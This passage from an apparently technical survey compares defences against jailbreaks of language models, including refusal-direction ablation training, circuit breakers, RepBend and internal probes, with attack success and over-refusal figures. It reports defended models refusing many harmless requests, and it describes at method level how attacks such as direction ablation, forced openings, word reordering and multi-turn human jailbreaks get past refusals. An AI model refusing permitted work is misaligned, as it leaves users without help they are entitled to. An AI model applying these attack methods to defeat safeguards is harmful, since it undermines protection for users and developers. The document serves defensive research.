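| Gemma-7B | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |

Refusal training used the same examples as ReFAT and differed only in that p was zero, so ReFAT's extra protection must come from the ablation. Latent adversarial training did better than ReFAT against suffixes on Llama, but it hardly protected the model against ablation. Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6 per cent of plain harmful requests after ReFAT, compared with 4.9 per cent after refusal training and 3.3 per cent after latent adversarial training.

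Some suffixes still got past ReFAT by switching the conversation to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from fairly uniform instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

### How close ablation comes to the worst case

Yu and colleagues also claim that ablation approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. They separately added the refusal direction and 99 random vectors of the same length to the activations, then ranked them by their effect on the safety score. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

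Random vectors are a weak baseline for the refusal direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction, so a direction known to control refusal should easily outperform 99 of them. A stricter test would compare it with the vector found by gradient search.

A further doubt is that the published formulas add the refusal direction instead of subtracting it, and define the score as one log-probability divided by the other, a ratio that falls as refusal becomes more likely. Read literally, the test shows that the direction is good at causing refusals, which was already known. The formulas may contain misprints, but either way the attack results are better evidence for ReFAT than the worst-case argument.

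### Random ablation and harmful openings

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random places in the network. For the token at position t in layer l, the activation becomes

h′ = h − Q M (r̂ · h) r̂

Q is 1 or 0 for the whole layer, and M is 1 or 0 for each token in it. Each is 1 with probability p. The method removes the refusal direction from a token in a given layer only when both are 1, which happens a quarter of the time at p = 0.5. Because it removes the direction in different places on every example, the model can't learn to depend on one layer or one position for its refusal. The method applies the same random removal to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts.

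DeepRefusal also trains the model to recover from a bad start. Some examples contain the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to continue with a refusal. This addresses a common weakness of safety training, which mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Xie and colleagues tested each component separately on Llama-3-8B and found the following attack success rates, in per cent:

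| Training | Optimised suffixes | Forced openings | Requests disguised as code | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 92.5 |
| Harmful openings only | 50.0 | 3.0 | 46.7 | 77.7 |
| Random ablation only | 50.0 | 83.7 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each component mainly protects against the attack it imitates. Suffixes succeeded less often only when the model had both components, perhaps because a suffix weakens the refusal direction and also makes the model more likely to begin with an agreeing word. With only one component, suffixes succeeded more often than on the original model.

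A larger p makes the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal was 20.0 per cent with no ablation, 28.5 per cent at p = 0.5 and 49.5 per cent at p = 1. Even at the chosen value of 0.5, Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of ten, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, compared with 6.27 after ordinary refusal training.

DeepRefusal computes its refusal direction once, before training. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing it during training, as ReFAT does, and found that ablation attacks succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4 per cent for ReFAT on the same model. Forced openings also succeeded against the recomputed version 76.2 per cent of the time, even though recomputing the direction should not have affected the training on harmful openings. Something else probably went wrong in that run, so it is poor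 evidence against ReFAT.

The protection varied across models. On Mistral-7B, requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time. On Llama-2-7B, ablating the original model's refusal direction no longer worked at all, but ablation succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time when the attacker computed a new direction from the trained model. The training had evidently moved refusal to a new direction that an attacker could still find.

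### Removing every direction found so far

ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove one refusal direction at a time during training, so a model can keep refusing by learning a single replacement direction. Coalson and Hong try to prevent this with fail-closed alignment, a term borrowed from security engineering, where a fail-closed lock stays shut when the power goes out. They call ordinary refusal fail-open because the model complies once an attack disables one direction.

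Their method repeats four steps, normally ten times:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Remove everything that lies along any combination of the listed directions, at every layer and token, whenever the model processes a harmful request.
4. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

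For the first step they use the gradient search by Wollschläger and colleagues, starting from the difference in means.

The third step needs some care because the directions may overlap. If r₁ to r_k are the directions found so far, the method computes perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space and places them in the columns of a matrix Q. It then removes the whole space from each activation:

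h′ = h − QQᵀh

For example, take r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 2). Removing r₁ gives (0, 1, 2). Removing r₂ from that gives (−0.48, 0.36, 2), which again has a component along r₁. In the formula, Q has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) because the two directions span the plane of the first two entries. This gives h′ = (0, 0, 2), which has no component along either direction.

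Training then balances two losses. The first makes each token yₜ of a refusal likely while the directions are missing:

L_safe = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | harmful request, earlier tokens; directions removed)

The second applies to harmless requests, with nothing removed. It compares the next-token probabilities of the original and current models:

L_harmless = Σₜ KL(P_original ‖ P_current)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. If the original model gives two possible tokens 50 per cent each and the new model gives them 80 and 20 per cent, the divergence is about 0.22. The total loss is the average of L_safe plus λ times the average of L_harmless, with λ = 1. On Gemma-2-2B, a model trained without L_harmless complied with 40.8 per cent of harmless requests and had an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent. A model trained with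 λ = 2 complied with 94.5 per cent of harmless requests and had an attack success rate of 1.8 per cent.

The training set has 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary ones and 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Coalson and Hong have the original model write almost all the answers, including the refusals, so that the model doesn't have to learn another model's style along with the new behaviour. On Gemma-2-2B, this made attack success 46.8 per cent lower than training on fixed answers from other sources.

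### Results on five models

Coalson and Hong tested the defences with the same six attacks they had used to study the refusal direction. They optimised the suffixes, the AutoDAN prompts and the prompts revised by a second model directly against each defended model. Average attack success over the six, in per cent, was:

| Model | No defence | Latent adversarial | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
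| Llama-2-7B | 14.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The overall average was 1.64 per cent for fail-closed training, 2.08 per cent for latent adversarial training and 3.25 per cent for DeepRefusal. Fail-closed training's lead over DeepRefusal is statistically significant, but its lead over latent adversarial training narrowly misses significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models. These calculations account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance differences between training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

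Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage on harmless requests. Models trained this way complied with 88.5 per cent of them, compared with 77.6 per cent for models given latent adversarial training. These figures are equally weighted averages of compliance on ordinary instructions and on XSTest, the set of harmless questions with alarming wording. Most of the difference comes from XSTest, where average compliance was 79.6 per cent for fail-closed training and 61.2 per cent for latent adversarial training.

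The XSTest comparison is slightly uneven because Coalson and Hong took the 200 dangerous-sounding requests in their training set from XSTest and tested on 50 others, while Sheshadri and colleagues' recipe does not include XSTest. Training on XSTest could therefore explain some of the gap. It is less likely to explain the gap with DeepRefusal, which complied with 59.6 per cent of the XSTest questions even though its recipe also includes XSTest examples.

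Fail-closed training can still increase over-refusal. On Llama-2-7B, compliance with the XSTest questions fell from 72 to 46 per cent.

### Whether the model has several ways to refuse

To check for redundancy, Coalson and Hong trained a second Llama-3-8B in the same way, except that each round removed only the newest direction. They then removed each model's ten directions one after another and counted harmful answers to 200 plain harmful requests. Attack success climbed steadily from 0 to 97 per cent in the second model, but reached only 1 per cent in the fail-closed model with all ten removed.

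Both models had the same number of training rounds, so the comparison is good evidence that removing the earlier directions matters. It is weaker evidence that the ten directions provide the redundancy, because training had already taught the fail-closed model to refuse with its listed directions missing. A model that still refuses without all ten must be using something else.

Measured separately, the ten directions also did not act as ten independent safeguards. When added to harmless requests, five of them reduced compliance below 80 per cent, three of those to below 10 per cent. On harmful requests, the first five directions were clearly active, but directions 6 to 10 were barely active. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may encode refusal through non-linear operations that a single direction can't capture, but they say they cannot fully explain why the method works.

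The method's test for whether a direction is new may be part of the explanation. A candidate of length 1 passes if the part of it outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001, so a candidate almost parallel to an earlier direction can qualify. The activation measurements count only that part, which could make a nearly repeated direction look inactive.

An attacker with access to the weights would search the finished model for a new direction instead of using the old list. Coalson and Hong also tested this attack. Removing a new difference-in-means direction had no effect on the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, but removing one found by gradient search gave 17 per cent attack success, compared with 93 per cent for the original model. Across four models and both ways of finding a direction, attack success averaged 2.5 per cent, compared with 11.8 for DeepRefusal and 22.4 for latent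 adversarial training. They removed only one new direction at a time, and a determined attacker could look for more.

In the same tests, attacking DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B by removing a new difference-in-means direction succeeded 16.0 per cent of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues, who developed DeepRefusal, had reported 0.2 per cent.

### Attacks that still succeed

FlipAttack, which reorders the words of a request, succeeded 82.0 per cent of the time against the original Gemma-2-9B and 21.5 per cent against the fail-closed version. Latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal each stopped it completely on Gemma-2-9B. A version that Coalson and Hong fine-tuned on refusals that follow harmful openings was also very vulnerable. In that version, FlipAttack reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4 per cent. Restoring the direction cut attack success to zero, whereas adding a random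 vector of the same length left it at 80.0 per cent. This control strengthens the case that the attack works by suppressing refusal, but Coalson and Hong do not report the same test on the fail-closed model.

Forced openings are a larger weakness. They succeeded 83.5 to 87.5 per cent of the time against the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, even though that model had the lowest average success rate across the six main attacks. Fail-closed training includes no examples of harmful openings. It still kept the success rate of forced openings at or below 5.5 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but Coalson and Hong acknowledge that some models may need training on such examples. DeepRefusal includes them, so combining the two methods would be a natural next step.

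Fail-closed models are also partly vulnerable to Best-of-N, an attack that keeps resubmitting a request with random changes to spelling and capital letters. It succeeded on 14 per cent of requests against the fail-closed Llama-2-7B after 7,200 attempts, down from 98 per cent for the original model. On the fail-closed Gemma-2-2B it succeeded on 12 per cent, slightly more than the 10 per cent with latent adversarial training and 8 per cent with DeepRefusal.

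On the more recent Granite-4.1-8B, DeepRefusal had a lower attack success rate than fail-closed training, 0.7 against 1.9 per cent. However, the DeepRefusal model answered only 38 per cent of harmless questions that sound alarming, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of the comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its published results. They tested DeepRefusal instead, but it uses a fixed refusal direction and harmful openings, so its results do not show how ReFAT would have performed. They tested only models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, none of which were trained to reason at length before answering. Larger models may spread refusal over more components, and reasoning models may refuse in a different way.

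Training takes a moderate amount of compute. Each update takes about two forward and two backward passes, but the method makes ten rounds through 9,700 examples, while DeepRefusal makes one pass through 6,500. Fewer rounds may be enough, since attack success on Gemma-2-2B had fallen to 1.2 per cent by the seventh round. With a quarter of the data in each round, average attack success on that model was 2.2 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent with all the data.

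### Repetitive refusals and the single direction

Fail-closed training breaks up a single refusal direction after ordinary training has created it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, finds that refusal becomes concentrated in one direction partly because of the way refusals begin. Many refusals in safety datasets open with the same word, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry".

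During training, the gradient for the first token of a refusal tells us how to change the final activation to make that token more likely. If r is the token, w_r is its column in the unembedding matrix W, and p holds the model's current probabilities for every token, the gradient is

g = Wp − w_r

Training moves the activation in the opposite direction, towards w_r. If every refusal begins with the same token, every harmful request contributes the same w_r, whatever its subject. This concentrates the training signal around one shared direction, unless the term Wp cancels it.

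Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix M whose rows are the vectors for the different requests:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values of M) / (largest squared singular value)

Each singular value measures how far the rows extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie on one line and rises as they spread out more evenly. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common token. For 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if they begin with 16 different tokens, each used five times.

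Labunets studied OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with public checkpoints from each stage of its training. For 60 requests from each of several datasets, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from each harmful one. The resulting differences had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. One small training step towards a refusal changed the activations with a similar stable rank and partly along the refusal direction. Steps towards compliant answers or random words moved activations the opposite way.

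Labunets then varied the openings directly by fine-tuning separate copies of the model on 40 harmless chemistry questions, paired with refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways. Each copy was trained until it refused at least 60 per cent of the questions, so that the copies would have similar refusal rates before ablation. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank, and ablating the refusal direction then removed fewer refusals. All the copies were trained on the same questions, so the content of the questions can't explain the difference.

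This suggests that developers could improve safety training simply by varying the wording of the refusals. Varied wording might also complement fail-closed training, which trains the model on its own refusals and therefore on whatever stock phrases they contain. But Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. The evidence comes from one model with about a billion parameters and small sets of English prompts. The only attack in the study removed a single direction from the activations, so the protection might not extend to an attacker who removes several directions or who can only write prompts.

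## Diverting the internal states that precede harmful output

Fail-closed training left Llama-3-8B vulnerable to forced openings, where the attacker writes the start of the answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had already proposed a defence that doesn't depend on the model refusing at the start. They reasoned that attackers can vary prompts endlessly, but a model writing harmful text has to pass through certain internal states whatever the prompt. If training makes those states unusable, the harmful answer should break off even after an attack has defeated the refusal.

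The name comes from the electrical switch that cuts the current when there is a fault. It has little to do with circuits in the sense used earlier, since Zou and colleagues picked two layers and changed the model's activations there without tracing which components produce harmful text.

### The two losses

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other gets low-rank adapters. Both read the same text, and the losses compare their activations at layers 10 and 20. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two activations, with a floor at zero:

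L_harmful = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

On text that the model should handle as before, the loss is the distance between them:

L_retain = ‖h_original − h_new‖

Suppose the frozen model's activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4). If the trained copy produces (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and so is the loss. If it produces (4, −3), the two vectors are perpendicular and the loss is 0. The opposite vector, (−3, −4), has a similarity of −1, but the floor makes the loss 0 here too. Training therefore stops pushing once the new state is perpendicular to the old one, instead of continuing towards its opposite.

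The weights on the two losses change over the course of training. At step t out of T,

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harmful + α(t/2T) L_retain

For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150, so during training the weight on disrupting harmful states falls from 10 to 5, while the weight on preserving everything else rises from 0 to 5. The adapters cover every linear layer up to layer 20, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

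Zou and colleagues used a language model without safety training to write the harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench test requests. The text to be preserved consisted of ordinary conversations, the XSTest questions and, for Llama, some refusals of harmful requests.

Llama already refuses harmful requests, so its activations when it reads one may be those that lead to a refusal, and disrupting them would damage its ability to refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that contained only the harmful answer, without the request. This lowered the attack success rate, averaged over six tests, from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent. Leaving refusals out of the preserved text lowered the rate further, to 0.6 per cent, but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

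### Why the output becomes incoherent

Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to imitate written refusals, whereas the circuit-breaker loss on harmful text specifies only what the activation must not resemble. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any direction meets that condition. The later layers then receive a vector unlike those they normally process and turn it into meaningless tokens. Zou and colleagues found that these vectors also often became much longer, although the training did not control their length.

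Llama can still refuse a plain request politely, because the preserved text includes refusals. The gibberish is meant for attacks that get past that refusal. In one test with a forced opening about making an illegal drug, the model's activations diverged from the original model's while it was still processing the opening. When the drug's name was lightly disguised, Mistral-7B's activations changed only after it had begun to generate text. Zou and colleagues describe this as common under attack, with the model starting a harmful answer but becoming incoherent before it reveals anything harmful.

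Zou and colleagues also tried sending the harmful states towards a fixed random vector, as an earlier method called RMU does to make models forget dangerous knowledge. This failed to train properly on Llama. On Mistral it lowered average attack success to 2.8 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the cosine loss, but the MT-Bench score was 7.1 instead of 7.5. They suggested directing the states towards the refusal direction or the token that ends an answer, and left both to future work. A developer could also detect the diversion with a probe, stop the output and show the user an ordinary refusal message.

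### The original results

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. R2D2 is the model trained against optimised suffixes.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Optimised suffixes | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prompts revised by a second model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
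| Translated requests | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Forced openings | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

R2D2 resisted suffixes slightly better than circuit breakers did, as expected from its training, but did much worse against most other attacks. It scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.60 for the original Mistral and 7.53 for Mistral with circuit breakers. The circuit breakers' result against forced openings is the most impressive, because their training used no attack prompts and the attack had previously worked on almost every request.

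The method also worked outside plain chat. When an attacker forced Llama to begin its answer by calling a software function, the share of harmful requests it carried out fell from 82 to 14 per cent. On a model that accepts images, the success rate of attacks using altered images fell from 91.0 to 14.3 per cent. Zou and colleagues also combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations in a model called Cygnet. It gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten tests, and attacks using optimised embeddings succeeded 7.9 per cent of the time.

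Llama's over-refusal rate, measured on 500 harmless requests from real conversations, rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent, and Mistral's rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent.

### What later tests found

Within days of the release of the code and models, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, reported a much larger rise in over-refusal, from 4 to 38.5 per cent. The two measurements are compatible because Thompson and Sklar used OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and few everyday requests do. A user who asks about medicines or computer security would notice the increase in refusals far more than one would expect from the 6.2 per cent figure.

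Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test in which the attacker adjusts the input embeddings directly. Their better optimised attack succeeded on 57.2 per cent of requests against Mistral and 51.7 per cent against Llama. When they also allowed 20 answers per request and counted any harmful answer as a success, the attack succeeded on every request for both models. They checked samples by hand and concluded that the automated judge had probably not exaggerated the result.

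The finding overturns the original figures of 15.7 and 9.6 per cent, but it does not show that circuit breakers are unusually weak, because three ordinary models also failed every time under the same test. The attack requires control of the embeddings, so it matters mainly for models whose weights are public. Zou and colleagues, who helped Schwinn and Geisler with the evaluation, had called the attack unrealistically strong.

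A more practical problem appeared when people attacked the models in conversation. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers who could only type into a chat. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes per tester. An attack counted as successful only if both human reviewers and a language model agreed that it was. The table compares the percentage of requests broken by the testers with the percentage broken by at least one of six automated attacks.

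| Defence on Llama-3-8B | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| Cygnet | 0 (Zou and colleagues' tests) | 70.4 |

Circuit breakers resisted the human testers best, but the testers still broke them on half the requests, in 13.9 minutes on average. Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers in automated tests but worse against people. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the automated and human results too closely, since the testers had several turns and several attempts. But over 90 per cent of the successful conversations on these requests, across all the defences tested, took more than one turn, so a test limited to single prompts would have missed most of them. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations.

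One tester reported that a single gibberish answer spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to restart from an earlier point. This is worse than a refusal for a legitimate user who triggers the defence by accident.

### RepBend: controlling where the states go

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, changed the loss to give training more control over the diverted states. Their method, RepBend, also compares a frozen model with a copy that has low-rank adapters. For each text, it computes the difference v between the new and the original activations. The loss has four terms, each with its own weight:

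L = w₁‖v_safe‖ − w₂‖v_unsafe‖ − w₃S + w₄KL

The first term keeps activations on safe text close to their original values, much as in circuit breakers. Safe text includes harmful requests followed by refusals. The second term rewards distance from the original activation on harmful answers. If an activation moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its cosine similarity to the original is still 1, so the circuit breaker loss would show no improvement, but RepBend would measure a distance of 5. This distance can also grow without limit, so the other terms have to constrain it.

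In the third term, S is the average cosine similarity between the new model's activations on different harmful requests. Raising S makes these activations point in more similar directions, which Yousefpour and colleagues intend to make refusals consistent. The fourth term is the same KL divergence on safe text that fail-closed training uses. Yousefpour and colleagues found that RepBend worked best when it acted on layer 20 and above, later than the layers used for circuit breakers.

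Eight attacks succeeded an average of 3.1 per cent of the time against Llama-3-8B trained with RepBend, compared with 8.0 per cent against the published circuit-breaker model and 34.0 per cent against the original. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 3.2, 11.7 and 60.6 per cent. Most of the gain on Llama came from white-box attacks. On the five black-box tests, attack success averaged 3.0 per cent against RepBend and 2.9 per cent against a circuit-breaker model that Yousefpour and colleagues trained themselves.

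Yousefpour and colleagues' largest gain is also their least certain. In their tests, attacks using optimised embeddings succeeded on 2.5 per cent of requests against RepBend on Mistral and on 21.7 per cent against the published circuit-breaker model. Schwinn and Geisler had broken that model every time, so these tests must have used a weaker form of the attack. How RepBend would fare against the stronger form is unknown.

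Each model does well on the kind of harmless request it trained on, so the differences between them on these requests reflect their training data more than their losses. The published circuit-breaker Llama, whose training data included XSTest, answered 85.8 per cent of XSTest questions, about as many as the original model, but only 52.4 per cent of the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The retrained version answered 89.2 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts, the same as RepBend, and attacks succeeded against it nearly as often as against the published version. RepBend's training data included WildJailbreak, and the retrained circuit breakers presumably used the same data.

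When Yousefpour and colleagues forced a model trained with RepBend to start its response with a harmful opening, it too continued with random tokens. They also found that fine-tuning on harmful data restored the harmful behaviour, and that the results could be sensitive to the weights of the four terms in RepBend's loss.

### The same defence on four models

Park and colleagues compared ASGuard with both methods on the past-tense attack, which neither was designed for. Their results, in per cent, differ so much between models that a test on one model says little about the next:

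| Model | Measure | Original | Circuit breakers | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | 42 | 0 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 28.9 | 84.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | 51 | 47 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 12.9 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Attack success | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 70.5 | 71.1 | 84.7 |
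| OLMo-2-7B | Attack success | 28 | 20 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 43.5 | 43.1 | 42.8 |

On Llama, circuit breakers stopped the attack completely but also made the model refuse most of the harmless prompts. On Qwen and Gemma they hardly changed either the attack's success or the refusals, most likely because the training barely took effect. Zou and colleagues chose their settings using validation attacks and used twice as large an α for Llama as for Mistral, so settings that suit one model may be too weak for another. Yousefpour and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the number of steps, and their RepBend worked on a larger Qwen model, cutting the success rate of plain harmful requests from 17.2 to 7.5 per cent. The table is therefore better evidence that these methods need careful tuning than that Qwen and Gemma can't be protected this way.

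### Harmful and harmless states on the same subject

Both methods assume that a model's activations are different when it produces harmful text than when it discusses the same subject harmlessly. If the two sets of activations overlap, the training cannot disrupt one set without disrupting the other.

Park and colleagues' figures for Llama suggest considerable overlap. The original model refused 88.5 per cent of toxic requests and 28.9 per cent of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. With circuit breakers, it barely distinguished between the two, refusing 85.1 per cent of the toxic requests and 84.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Some of Li and colleagues' testers similarly had the impression that the model reacted to particular terms. It can't be reacting only to English keywords, though, because circuit breakers also worked on requests translated into languages such as Thai and Zulu.

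Yousefpour and colleagues offer some evidence that training can create the missing separation. They compared activations on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and found that the two groups were further apart after RepBend, especially in the later layers. But the prompts came from WildJailbreak, one of the training sources, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar subjects. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection against other categories depended largely on their similarity to the one used in training. Protection carried over better from a broad category such as illegal activities than from a narrow one such as cybercrime.

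A conversation can also lead a model to represent harmful output as harmless. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that under Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, safety-trained models often represented their answers as more benign than harmful, and increasingly so as the conversation went on. This undermines the assumption behind circuit breakers that harmful output comes with the same internal state however the attacker obtained it. If the state depends on the preceding conversation, the training examples have to include multi-turn attacks.

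Zou and colleagues say their method covers only content a model should never produce, so it cannot block injected instructions that look harmless.

Where the states are separable, a developer can also read them without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data as the circuit breakers and stopped the answer as soon as a probe flagged any token. They set the threshold to give about the same over-refusal on everyday requests as circuit breakers. On Llama, average attack success over five tests fell from 32.6 per cent to 9.0 per cent with a linear probe, 6.8 per cent with a small neural network and 3.1 per cent with circuit breakers. On Mistral, it fell from 80.6 per cent to 19.0, 14.3 and 11.2 per cent respectively. No attacker optimised against the probes, so the real gap between them and circuit breakers may be wider. Even so, the probes achieved much of the reduction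 and left the developer free to answer with a polite refusal.

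## Added modules that read internal signals and correct the model

A developer can extend a probe like Zou and colleagues' into a module that reads the model's activations, detects attacks, and blocks or corrects the answer. Attacks usually weaken the internal signs of harm without erasing them, so the module still has a signal to read. Even if it reads that signal accurately, the module can fail if its threshold is wrong or its corrections make ordinary answers worse.

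### Linear probes

The simplest reader is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose w = (1, 0.5, −0.5), b = −0.5 and h = (2, 1, 2). Then w·h + b = 2 + 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the probe estimates a 73 per cent chance that the request is harmful.

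To train the probe, a developer runs the model on labelled harmful and harmless requests, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. A probe on a vector of 4,096 entries has 4,097 trained numbers and needs about as many multiplications per reading, which is negligible next to the billions in the model itself. A sparse autoencoder, another common tool for reading activations, learns its features without labels.

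A probe's accuracy depends on its training examples and on where in the model it reads. If all the harmful examples are plain requests, the probe may learn a pattern that attacks remove. It may also fail if it reads only the last token of the prompt, where adversarial suffixes are known to suppress refusal. The next three detectors are designed to avoid these problems by reading many attention heads, tokens or layers.

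### Averaging the strongest signals

Yin and colleagues tested whether the signals that survive an attack are strong enough to detect it. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Project the output of each component, at the end of the instruction, onto the refusal direction.
2. Subtract the component's average on harmless prompts and divide by its standard deviation on them.
3. Keep only components whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3.
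4. Average the m highest of the remaining scores, and flag the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose four components have standardised scores of 5, 3, 0 and −2, and m is 2. The detector averages 5 and 3 to get 4, whereas the average of all four would be 1.5. If an attack pushes some components' scores far down, the detector leaves them out of the average, so they don't offset the high scores.

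This selection matters more on some models than on others. Yin and colleagues say that m is typically much smaller than the number of candidates, which is true of Gemma-2-27B (38 of 952). But the best setting for Llama-3-8B was 875 of 1,055, so the detector averages most of the candidates on that model. The candidates must include more than attention heads, since Llama-3-8B has only 1,024 heads.

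Yin and colleagues call the detector training-free because it involves no gradient training. It still needs labelled prompts to choose the components and more to set m and the threshold. It requires one forward pass of the model.

They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

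The researchers averaged the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts on each of ten test sets, then weighted the test sets by size. On Llama-3-8B, the detector scored 0.888, while the model's own refusals scored 0.797 and WildGuard, a separate language model trained to classify harmful requests, scored 0.880. On Qwen-7B, the detector scored 0.860 and the model's own refusals 0.506. The detector did worst on Llama-2-7B, scoring 0.752, largely because it scored only 0.649 on the largest test set.

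The detector's narrow lead over WildGuard comes from one test set, ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations that has a fifth of the weight in the overall score. The detector scored 0.804 on it and WildGuard 0.707. WildGuard did better on all three sets of adversarial prompts, where one would expect the detector to benefit from reading internal signals that survive an attack. The detector is still impressive for how little computation it adds, because WildGuard has to run a second model on every prompt.

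The detector still often flags harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. With Llama-3-8B, it wrongly flagged 58.2 per cent of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. This was lower than the 67.1 per cent that the model itself wrongly refused, but far too high for a product. The detector may also flag harmless role-play, because some of the components respond to the wording of an attack as well as to the harmful request inside it.

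### Searching every token

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors often read signals from the wrong place. They ran models on pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that differed by one word. They then copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless run and recorded which copies caused a refusal.

Over 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. It faded over the following tokens and partly recovered at the end of the prompt. In a larger test on Llama-3.2-3B, copying the activations of a single token just after the harmful word caused a refusal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the last token. The difference disappeared when the researchers copied activations from six tokens at once, though their prompts were so short that the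 two six-token windows overlapped.

Reading earlier tokens has another advantage. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the request's activations can't be changed by a suffix or by a forced opening, which comes after the whole prompt. A role-play script placed before the request can still change them.

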